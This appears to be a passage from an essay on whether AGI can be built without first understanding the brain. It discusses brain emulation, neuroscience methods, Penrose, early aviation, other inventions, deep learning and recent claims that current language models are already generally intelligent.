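Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include gap junctions, hormones, neuropeptides and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Robin Hanson thinks an emulation can leave out most physical detail. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, a reply to two critics of emulation, he first points out that someone who had the resources to copy every detail of a brain wouldn't need to know which ones mattered.

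Copying every detail of a brain is impractical, so Hanson's other argument is more important. A brain is a signal processor, which takes in signals from the senses, transforms them and sends signals to the muscles. Like any physical object, it also has a vast number of other properties, such as the position of each molecule. If all of these affected the signals, noise would swamp them. A signal processor can therefore work only if its signals are largely insulated from the rest of its physical state, so a copy needs to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them.

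Hanson cites artificial ears, which let many deaf people hear speech although they reproduce very little of the physics of an ear. Brains also keep working fairly well after a knock on the head or a couple of drinks, even though both disturb a great many molecules. These examples give a reason to expect a brain to be easier to emulate than a hurricane, because a brain has to keep its signals distinguishable from noise and a hurricane has no such requirement.

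However, the argument doesn't establish which properties carry signals or how many do. The worm's neuropeptides carry signals, even though they looked like background chemistry on a wiring diagram. Nor does the brain's tolerance of one disturbance show that it would tolerate others. It copes with a small drop in temperature, for example, but a few milligrams of some drugs can cause hallucinations.

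Evolution also doesn't favor tidy designs. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit relied on parts of the chip that had no wired connection to its output, apparently through some stray physical effect. Anyone copying the circuit from its wiring diagram would have left those parts out. But a conventional circuit can also tell two tones apart, so the stray effect mattered only to someone copying Thompson's circuit.

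A biologist who commented on Hanson's post suggested that long-term memory might be an exception, because alcohol and concussion can stop people forming memories while they can still think. Hanson replied that writing and reading memories is part of signal processing, so it should be robust too. His reply doesn't explain why memory fails first. If memories do depend on fragile molecular details, that would be a serious problem for copying a particular person, but less serious for AGI, which could form its own memories if its designers gave it a way to.

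### What neuroscientists would learn from a microprocessor

Engineers could do without most of the detail if they knew the brain's algorithms. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could discover much simpler algorithms. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. They used a simulation that tracked every transistor and wire while the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, so they had better data than any neuroscientist has had about a brain.

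"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first reports the effects of disabling a chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what people lose after damage to part of the brain. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three video games tested from starting, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. Each of these transistors helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that some games needed and others didn't, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that any of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

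The other methods gave similar results. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Parts of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of this revealed that the chip works by repeatedly fetching an instruction from memory and carrying it out.

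Jonas and Kording conclude that more data won't be enough without better methods. They acknowledge that brains differ from processors and that three games are a narrow range of behaviour. Neuroscientists also do better when they have a good hypothesis to test. For example, they have found a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass. The active part of the ring moves as the fly turns. So the methods can uncover an algorithm when its physical layout makes it easy to recognise and researchers know what to look for.

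The study gives a reason to doubt that engineers will soon get the brain's algorithms from neuroscience. But it also weakens the argument that the algorithms must be extraordinarily complicated because nobody has found them. Neuroscience's present methods failed on a chip whose workings undergraduates learn, so they could fail on a brain whether or not its algorithms are simple. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the brain's main algorithms are simple enough for engineers to use. Suppose also that present methods would fail to find them with probability 0.9 if they are that simple and 0.99 if they aren't. The failure should then lower this credence only to about 0.48.

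The study is encouraging for people who want to copy brains, because its simulation of the chip ran the games correctly without any help from the methods that failed to explain it. The simulation was built from a complete wiring diagram, which came from photographs of the chip's surface. It worked because the engineers who built it knew what a transistor does. Neurons vary far more than transistors, so learning what each one does would be much harder.

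Neuroscientists also disagree about whether networks that predict brain activity will explain it, and several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on training such networks, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to help produce a new, function-based definition of understanding the brain. A network that predicted a brain's responses without explaining them would help someone copy the brain but would not give an engineer a procedure to program.

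### A process that no program can imitate

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding involves something no computer can do. He began with Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose held that if some set of rules captured everything a mathematician could ever prove, the mathematician could still see that the unprovable statement was true, so the rules wouldn't capture everything. He concluded that no program can do what mathematicians do.

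The usual objection is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent. A program that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning might be far too complicated for that person to check. People also make mistakes, so the rules that describe their reasoning may be inconsistent. Most logicians and philosophers who have written on the argument reject it for reasons like these.

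Penrose accepted that thought is physical, so he needed a physical process that no program can imitate. A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum systems, though perhaps very slowly, so he proposed new physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several alternative states. Penrose suggested that gravity makes a large enough superposition collapse into one of those states, and that no algorithm can determine which. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

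There is little evidence that the brain uses quantum superpositions, and some evidence against it. Warm, wet surroundings quickly destroy superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve impulse takes about 10⁻³ seconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still shorter than a nerve impulse, though they argued that cells might extend it. Researchers under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for radiation predicted by the simplest theory in which gravity collapses superpositions. They found none, which ruled out that version of the theory but not all others.

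Supporters sometimes cite a 2024 experiment in which rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. This suggests that microtubules have some role in how anaesthetics work. The experiment doesn't show that microtubules use superpositions, and even if they did, that wouldn't mean a computer couldn't simulate them.

Penrose's proposal requires at least four things to be true: that large superpositions last long enough in neurons, that gravity makes them collapse, that no algorithm can determine the outcome, and that intelligence depends on this process. A generous credence of 0.2 in each, assuming the ones before it are true, gives a credence of 0.0016 in all four, or about 1 in 600. Someone who accepts the argument from Gödel's theorem would have a much higher credence, because they already believe that some such process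 must exist. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the mathematical argument, and new discoveries about the brain may do little to settle it.

Even if Penrose is right, an artificial machine could use the same process as the brain, as Chalmers replied. Brains grow out of ordinary food and work at body temperature, so such a machine shouldn't need exotic materials or conditions. But it would be harder to build, because engineers would have to discover the new physics and learn to control it, or else grow the machine out of living neurons.

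### Planets that don't calculate

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, raised a doubt that doesn't depend on new physics. A planet follows an orbit that equations describe, without calculating anything. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, develops this point from Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* and adds the example of a soap bubble, which takes the shape with the smallest surface without calculating that shape. The brain might also produce intelligent behaviour without calculating it. If so, the fact that brains do this efficiently wouldn't show that a computer could, because calculating the result of a physical process can take far more effort than the process itself seems to require.

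This is a reasonable objection to the claim that an intelligent computer must be affordable because the brain runs on 20 watts. It doesn't show that one is impossible in principle, since Topper grants that a sufficiently fine simulation of a brain would behave intelligently. He later decided that the argument fails, partly because he could no longer say what it meant for a bubble to get its shape "for free".

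Nature also doesn't always solve the hard problem it seems to solve. If someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film between the pegs is supposed to form the shortest network connecting them, and computer scientists believe that finding this network is intractable in general. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried it, the film sometimes formed a network that was fairly good but not the shortest. A computer can also find a fairly good network quickly, and people usually manage with fairly good answers too.

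Nobody can live on a simulated planet, but a simulated signal processor, such as a brain, sends out the same signals as the original, and those signals can be used to control a robot or write an essay. It is uncertain how much calculation is needed to produce them. Encouragingly, Spieler and colleagues used a simple calculation to reproduce most of what a very detailed physical model of a neuron does. However, their result covers only one neuron, and a whole brain might contain effects that take more calculation to reproduce.

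### What each discovery would change

The last column below gives a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Possible discovery | Claim it would weaken | How likely current neuroscience makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence depends on chemical signals and other details that wiring diagrams omit | That people will build AGI soon by copying a brain | Likely, since such details already matter to simple behaviour in worms and flies |
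| Each cortical neuron needs far more computation than a simple artificial neuron | That people will build AGI soon by copying a brain | Likely, but estimates of how much more have fallen sharply |
| Long-term memory depends on fragile molecular details | That people can find out how to copy an adult brain with its memories | Open |
| The brain's algorithms are too intricate for people to work out | That people can find out how to build AGI by programming those algorithms | Open, because present methods could fail either way |
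| Calculating what a brain does takes vastly more effort than the brain needs | That people can find out how to build an intelligent digital computer with the resources they have | Likely for an exact simulation, but there is little evidence of it for intelligent behaviour |
| Thought depends on large-scale quantum computation | That people can find out how to build AGI by emulating a brain on ordinary computers | Very unlikely |
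| Thought depends on a physical process that no program can imitate | That a digital computer can be intelligent, though other artefacts still could be | Very unlikely, with no direct evidence for it |

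## Whether a thing must be understood before it can be built

Ignorance of the brain counts against AGI only if engineers have to understand the brain before they can build an intelligent machine. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves defended this premise in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. In the central passage, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that faster computers would not be enough. Engineers would also need much better software, and creating it "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Allen and Greaves thought scientists had only begun to gain that understanding.

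People who are sure that AGI is possible can also think that we must understand it before we can build it. Deutsch wrote that expecting to create an AGI without first understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. He thought we needed a theory of how an AGI would work, and that it would have to come from philosophy. Allen and Greaves thought we needed a theory of how people think, so only their version makes building an AGI depend on progress in neuroscience.

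### Three routes and a brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the article's argument into steps. Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software for human-level AI, and thought all of them unlikely to succeed by 2045:

- **Understanding the brain in detail.** This would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, which advances irregularly and shows no sign of speeding up exponentially.
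- **Duplicating a brain.** Even with good scans, engineers would need to know how the parts behave, and scientists knew little about that.
- **Building something equivalent from scratch.** AI research seemed far from this and wasn't improving exponentially either.

Allen and Greaves also thought that a "complexity brake" slows progress. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. The passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake* contrasts the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. Evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, Allen and Greaves wrote, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

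The complexity brake is real in some fields, but it isn't a general law. One reader of *The Complexity Brake* objected that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both are right, since Newton's laws made planets' orbits easy to calculate but also raised new problems, such as how three bodies move under one another's gravity.

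Neuroscientists' tools have improved quickly. According to the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. But Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor suggests that more data may not bring understanding, so this progress helps more with duplicating a brain than with explaining one. AI Impacts also says that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how far the field has to go or how fast it is moving. Without such a measure, slow progress can't show that a field will miss a particular date.

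Their list also weakens their premise, because it includes building something equivalent from scratch, which doesn't obviously require understanding human cognition. To rule that option out, they relied on the state of AI research in 2011. That evidence was soon out of date, because the networks that did so well on ImageNet appeared the following year.

Suppose, for illustration, that three attempts have independent probabilities of failing by some date: 0.95 for understanding the brain, 0.9 for duplicating one and 0.6 for building from scratch. The probability that all three fail is then 0.51. If it became certain that nobody would understand the brain by that date, that probability would rise only to 0.54.

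Allen and Greaves were arguing about when machines might surpass people. They supposed it could happen one day, but expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

### How much design there is to understand

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen and Greaves claimed, because the genome is too small to describe such a brain. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing every connection's target would take about 450 trillion bytes. By Kurzweil's count, the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. He concluded that the brain consists mostly of repeated patterns, including about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex. Learning adds much more information, but AI systems can learn too.

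The biologist PZ Myers had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. In an article carried by Gizmodo, he gave the example of a protein called RHEB, whose role depends on how it interacts with three other proteins. Biologists couldn't work this out from the protein's structure and had to discover it by experiment. The genome is short partly because so much of the process of building a brain depends on the chemistry of cells, and anyone trying to predict a brain from its genome would have to understand that chemistry.

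A short description can also be very hard to find. A few lines of code can generate a billion digits of π, but someone who saw only a thousand digits from the middle would probably take them for random numbers. Kurzweil's argument therefore puts an upper limit on how much design the brain can contain, but it doesn't show that people can work out that design. The argument does count against the idea that evolution tuned every circuit separately.

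Kurzweil agreed that researchers would need to understand how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and he hoped this understanding would suggest methods to AI engineers. He also said that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If he was right, Allen and Greaves's premise was already false of much of AI in 2011.

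### Copying without understanding

Hanson rejected the premise for brain emulation as well. Allen and Greaves had argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. They wrote that hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons had all led to the same conclusion. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, Hanson answered that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly. A century ago, people built aeroplanes because discovering the principles of flight was much easier than simulating a bird. That doesn't show that people must understand a brain in the abstract before emulating it.

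Hanson compares emulating a brain to playing a recording. Someone who knows nothing about music can reproduce a song this way because the recording contains enough detail. Cannon (2011) likewise argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can simulate systems they don't understand by scanning them.

Comparing an emulated brain to a recording makes emulation look a little too easy. A recording has to reproduce only one performance, but an emulated brain has to respond sensibly to events that never happened to the original. Its makers would need to know how each part responds to any input it might receive, and Allen and Greaves were right that scientists knew little about this. This is still knowledge of the parts rather than of cognition, though, and the fly models suggest that rough knowledge of the parts can be enough to reproduce some simple behaviour.

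Copying everything can also be much harder than doing the same job another way. A hiker can find north with a magnetised needle, but AI Impacts' *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics* points out that birds can sense magnetic fields with their eyes, and that a simulation of their navigation may have to include quantum effects.

### A simple learner and a complicated result

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks neuroscientists may never explain everything the brain does, but engineers can build AGI from its main principles anyway. One of his examples is a small cluster of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still find its mechanism very complicated, but all it does is produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can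 work out what that is and write a program that does the same thing, however strangely the neurons do it.

Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. The two tasks have different standards of success. An account of human intelligence has to explain a known list of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. To understand everything a worm's nervous system does for its survival, a biologist would have to work out whether each chemical quirk is a side effect or an adaptation to some event that happens once in a dozen generations. Byrnes agrees that explaining one particular behaviour of the worm, such as fleeing a predator, would be far easier than explaining human intelligence. If he is right, the failure to understand the worm's 302 neurons is poor evidence about AGI.

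His argument depends on separating a learning algorithm from what it learns. An adult's brain contains a vocabulary, a map of the neighbourhood and thousands of other things that no gene specified. Neuroscientists who record from adult brains mostly see the results of learning, and those who study newborns mostly see instincts. Neither group has a clear view of the learning algorithm, which is what an engineer would most like to copy. That algorithm could be fairly simple even if its results are too complicated for anyone to describe.

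Byrnes thinks the neocortex, the large folded sheet that forms most of the human brain's surface, runs roughly the same algorithm everywhere. This has some experimental support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. In 2000, they reported that cells there came to respond to the angles of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly.

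But similar tissue doesn't guarantee a simple algorithm, and children may depend on a lot of inborn structure to learn as quickly as they do. Byrnes is much less confident that people can find tidy explanations for the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain many instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations and hurt in 499, with no neat reason for it. He doesn't think AGI needs most of these instincts. He also admits that he expects AGI within a few decades because he has a gut feeling that researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex works.

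### Newcomb's argument against the aeroplane

Birds prove that things heavier than air can fly, but few people before 1903 could say what a machine would need in order to fly. In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry even one person would require "some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's main argument was the square-cube law. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. The smallest machines should therefore be the easiest to fly. He pointed out that most flying animals are insects and that the condor, among the largest, reportedly flies with difficulty after a big meal. He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing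 heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but for a wing of a given shape and angle, lift is proportional to area times the square of speed. If a machine becomes *k* times as long, its weight grows by a factor of *k*³ and its wing area by *k*², so its speed has to grow by only √*k*. A machine 100 times as long has to fly 10 times as fast, and it needs about 10 times as much power per kilogram if air resistance stays the same fraction of its weight. Small machines do have an advantage, as Newcomb thought, but a big one with a good engine can still fly.

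Newcomb knew that speed helps keep a plane in the air. In a later essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he calculated that a speed of no more than a few hundred feet a second would let a plane ten feet square carry a man. But he asked how the pilot would ever stop, since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. Today in Science History dates the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Their machine had about five times the wing area Newcomb had assumed and flew at only about 45 feet a second, slow enough to land.

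Newcomb's argument about materials failed for a similar reason. He wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet that size would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, but it would sag under its own weight. The Wrights got stiffness from the arrangement of the parts. They made two wings out of spruce and cotton cloth and joined them with struts and diagonal wires, much as engineers build a bridge.

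Newcomb also thought that a machine would be at a serious disadvantage without muscles, which are flexible and respond instantly to the brain. But a propeller doesn't have to flap, so it doesn't need muscles. Light engines also already existed. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes John Stringfellow's one-horsepower steam engine, which was exhibited in 1868 and weighed 16 pounds. The Wrights' petrol engine was only slightly lighter for its power, at about 15 pounds per horsepower, although it could run for longer than a small steam engine.

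Some of Newcomb's cautions were sound. He wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", because a flying machine also has to lift its pilot. Similarly, the example of the brain does not prove that a computer can be intelligent. He rejected the argument that past wonders show nothing is impossible, and gave squaring the circle as a counterexample. In the 1903 essay he also argued that airships were a better prospect than aeroplanes because only airships become more efficient as they get bigger. For a while he was right, since airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic from 1928, and aeroplanes didn't offer a regular service until 1939.

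Newcomb mistook a list of difficulties for a proof. Alexander Graham Bell had suggested avoiding the square-cube law by changing the design as the machine grew, so that it resembled many small machines joined together. Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true" and that his law applied only to machines of the same design. He had therefore shown only that some designs wouldn't work, but he still concluded that the case against flight by any combination of known materials, machines and forces was as complete as a demonstration of a physical fact could be.

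### What the Wrights knew and didn't know

The Wrights had no theory of why a wing produces lift. Wilhelm Kutta published part of the modern explanation in 1902, but they didn't use it, and Ludwig Prandtl didn't extend it to complete wings until 1918. They also couldn't explain everything that birds do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, many people who watched buzzards glide for miles without flapping didn't know that the birds were using rising air, and flapping flight still lacks a complete theory.

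The Wrights did have measurements. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. Engineers of the time calculated lift, in pounds, as *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*, where *S* is the wing area in square feet, *V* is the speed in miles an hour, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for air. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights found from their gliders that it was about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about half. For a wing area of 510 square feet, a speed of 30 miles an hour and a *C* of 0.5, their value gives a lift of about 757 pounds, slightly more than the roughly 745 pounds that the machine and its pilot weighed.

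The Wright brothers also learned from birds how to steer. Wilbur saw that birds balance by changing the shape of their wings, so the brothers built a glider whose pilot could twist its wings with cables. They needed to know what the birds did, but not how the birds' nerves and muscles did it.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had most other advantages over the Wright brothers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* reports that he had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years, flown large powered models and received $50,000 from the War Department. His engine produced more than 50 horsepower, compared with the Wrights' 12, but his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew.

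The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay gives engines more of the credit. A graph of historical engines shows that people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. On this view, engine progress determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who did it first. Langley's crash shows that a powerful engine wasn't enough by itself. The essay could still be right about the decade, because even clumsy designs would have flown with much better engines.

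The same essay argues that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that building AI will be hard. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do. A brain ten times as big would use far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution would favor clever shortcuts instead. The brain would therefore look mysterious whether or not engineers could match it with a simple network ten times the size.

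"Almost no evidence" is a slight exaggeration. Finding a simple, legible algorithm in the brain would have been strong evidence that AGI was within reach, so not finding one is some evidence that it wasn't. That evidence is weak if neuroscientists' methods would probably have missed such an algorithm, as they did with the microprocessor.

People built aeroplanes before they understood birds or had a good theory of wings, but they had already learned a lot about flying machines. NASA's documentary history of aerodynamics (2023) describes the decades of research on wing shapes and other basic problems that followed.

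### Other inventions and their theories

The essay on birds and planes calls flight only weak evidence about AI and asks whether it is typical. Some other inventions resemble flight in how much people understood before building them, and others don't.

| Technology | Natural example known beforehand | First success | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | None | 1712 | Thermodynamics, about 1850 |
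| Vaccination | People who had caught cowpox resisted smallpox | 1796 | Germ theory and immunology, late 19th century |
| Aspirin | Willow bark relieves pain | 1897 | John Vane explained its action in 1971 |
| Aeroplane | Birds | 1903 | Theory of lift, 1902 to 1918 |
| Nuclear reactor | None | 1942 | Fission explained in 1939 |
| Gold from another element | None | 1941 | Nuclear physics, early 20th century |
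| Fusion power station | The Sun | None yet | Fusion in stars explained in the 1930s |

The people behind the early successes were less ignorant than they seem. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 steam engine relied on the discovery that air has pressure. It condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere then pushed the piston down. Edward Jenner could vaccinate people without any theory of immunity because their immune systems did the difficult part. Aspirin also acts on a body that already works. Someone building AGI has to supply the whole mechanism, so steam engines and aeroplanes are better comparisons than medicines.

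Nuclear power fits Allen and Greaves's premise well. It is hard to imagine anyone building a reactor by trial and error, because a chain reaction needs the right amount of uranium in the right arrangement, and physicists had to calculate both. Natural reactors had formed in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, but nobody knew this until 1972.

The alchemists were attempting something possible. In 1941 physicists made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons. But alchemists used heat, acids and other chemical methods, which rearrange the electrons around atoms. Changing one element into another requires changing the nucleus, which typically takes about a million times more energy. The alchemists' methods could never have worked, and nobody could have known this before physicists discovered the nucleus. A sceptic about AGI can reasonably say that today's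 engineers may be in the same position.

Fusion shows that people can have both a natural example and a sound theory and still wait generations for a machine. Physicists know how the Sun produces its energy and have been trying to build fusion reactors since about 1950, but nobody has a commercial fusion power station. The Sun is also a poor design to copy. Its core generates only about 280 watts per cubic metre, similar to a compost heap, and its total output is large because it is enormous. A useful reactor has to run at about ten times the core's temperature. *Existential risk from AI* quotes a passage in which Allen and Greaves group fusion with neuroscience and cancer research as fields where breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule.

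Four of the seven technologies in the table worked before anyone had a full theory of them, but that count is a poor measure of how often inventors succeed without a theory. It depends on which inventions are listed and what counts as a theory, and people remember successes much better than failures. For every remedy that worked, like willow bark, healers tried a great many that did nothing.

Another problem is that the list can only suggest what share of successful inventions came before their theories, while a forecaster wants to know what share of attempts without a theory succeed. A theory could be a great help even if half of all successes came without one. Suppose inventors made 1,000 attempts without a theory and 100 with one, and 20 of each succeeded. Half the successes would have come without a theory, but the success rate would have been 2 per cent without one and 20 per cent with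 one.

People built working steam engines before anyone had developed thermodynamics, so it is false that people can never build what they don't understand. Nuclear reactors, however, were built only after physicists had learned how fission works. These examples leave open whether people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

### Networks that engineers train

Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, is more relevant to the question than any of these inventions. Engineers choose the size and general layout of a network of simple units, but not the strengths of the connections between them. They start with random strengths, show the network an example, measure its error, and change each strength slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

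Suppose a neural network has one connection, which multiplies its input by a strength *w*, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. If each training step subtracts 0.05 times the slope from *w*, the first step raises *w* to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. After ten steps the output is 5.98. The programmer had to know how to calculate the slope but didn't have to know that the right value of *w* was 3. Large language models have billions of such numbers, and nobody knows in advance what any of them should be.

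Researchers can explain only fragments of what large neural networks do, even after building them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into waves and combined them using trigonometry. No one had programmed it to do this, and the method took careful work to discover, although a child could learn the task.

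AI did take ideas from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe the nervous system, proposed that neurons are logical devices that are either on or off, and that networks of them can calculate. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), this accidentally laid the foundation for AI, although the historian Matthew Cobb notes that real nervous systems aren't wired that way. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Their discovery inspired the design of the networks that later did well on ImageNet.

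But engineers built artificial neural networks without using most of what neuroscientists know. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay quotes a friend's list of differences between brains and artificial networks. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each connection affects the network's error, whereas the brain seems to use something more like strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. Standard networks have no glial cells or neurotransmitters, and they don't grow new neurons. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes how neuroscience and AI have diverged, though it suggests that neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term.

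Engineers' knowledge of neural networks is much like the Wrights' knowledge of wings. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models of different sizes predicted text. When data and computing power weren't the limit, making a model ten times as big reduced a standard measure of its average error by about 16 per cent. Engineers could use this figure to plan a bigger model without knowing why it held, as the Wrights did with their lift coefficients. They can't use it to predict which abilities the bigger model will have.

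A defender of Allen and Greaves could object that these networks depend on human intelligence because they learn from text that people wrote. This is true, but engineers collected the text without any theory of how brains produce it.

Allen and Greaves's premise therefore fails for conversation, programming and the other things that trained networks now do well. It could still be true of some ability that networks lack. A sceptic who argues this would have to name the ability, show that general intelligence requires it, and explain why engineers couldn't reach it by training networks or by trial and error. It isn't enough to point out that nobody knows how the brain does it, because engineers trained networks to write sentences when nobody knew how the brain produces them.

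## Whether existing AI systems settle the question

Whatever is actual is possible, so an existing AGI would prove that people can build one, whether or not anyone understands the brain.

This rule helps even someone who is unsure whether existing systems count as AGI. Suppose this person has a credence of 0.4 that an AGI already exists, and 0.9 that people can find out how to build one if none exists yet. Their total credence that people can find out how is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. If they learn how little neuroscientists can explain about the brain and lower the 0.9 to 0.6, the total falls only to 0.76. The 0.4 stays the same because a gap in neuroscience is not evidence about what existing machines can do.

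### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current large language models are generally intelligent. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. A system reaches the first if it can hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they recognised the actual humans. The second tier requires expert ability in several fields, such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues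 held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we call people intelligent on much weaker evidence.

They excused the models' known weaknesses by pointing to people who share them. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, but nobody doubted his intelligence. People also confidently assert things they misremember. In their view, it doesn't matter that language models learn from far more examples than a child does, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

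In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that the definition had shifted. If AGI means doing almost everything people can do, it isn't biased to count tasks that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Each gap in a system's abilities is also easier to excuse alone than in combination with others. Someone who can't move may be highly intelligent, and so may someone who can't form new memories, but a system with many such gaps could fail at a large share of the tasks in the definition.

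### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for visual processing and zero for storing long-term memories. It had to relearn the context in every interaction.

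The total score is only a rough guide. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for memory and still be badly impaired. They think developers disguise weak memory by feeding models very long inputs, such as all the code for a large program. A behavioural definition gives no obvious reason to forbid this, since people keep notebooks, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs aren't enough when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't cover the systems of late 2026.

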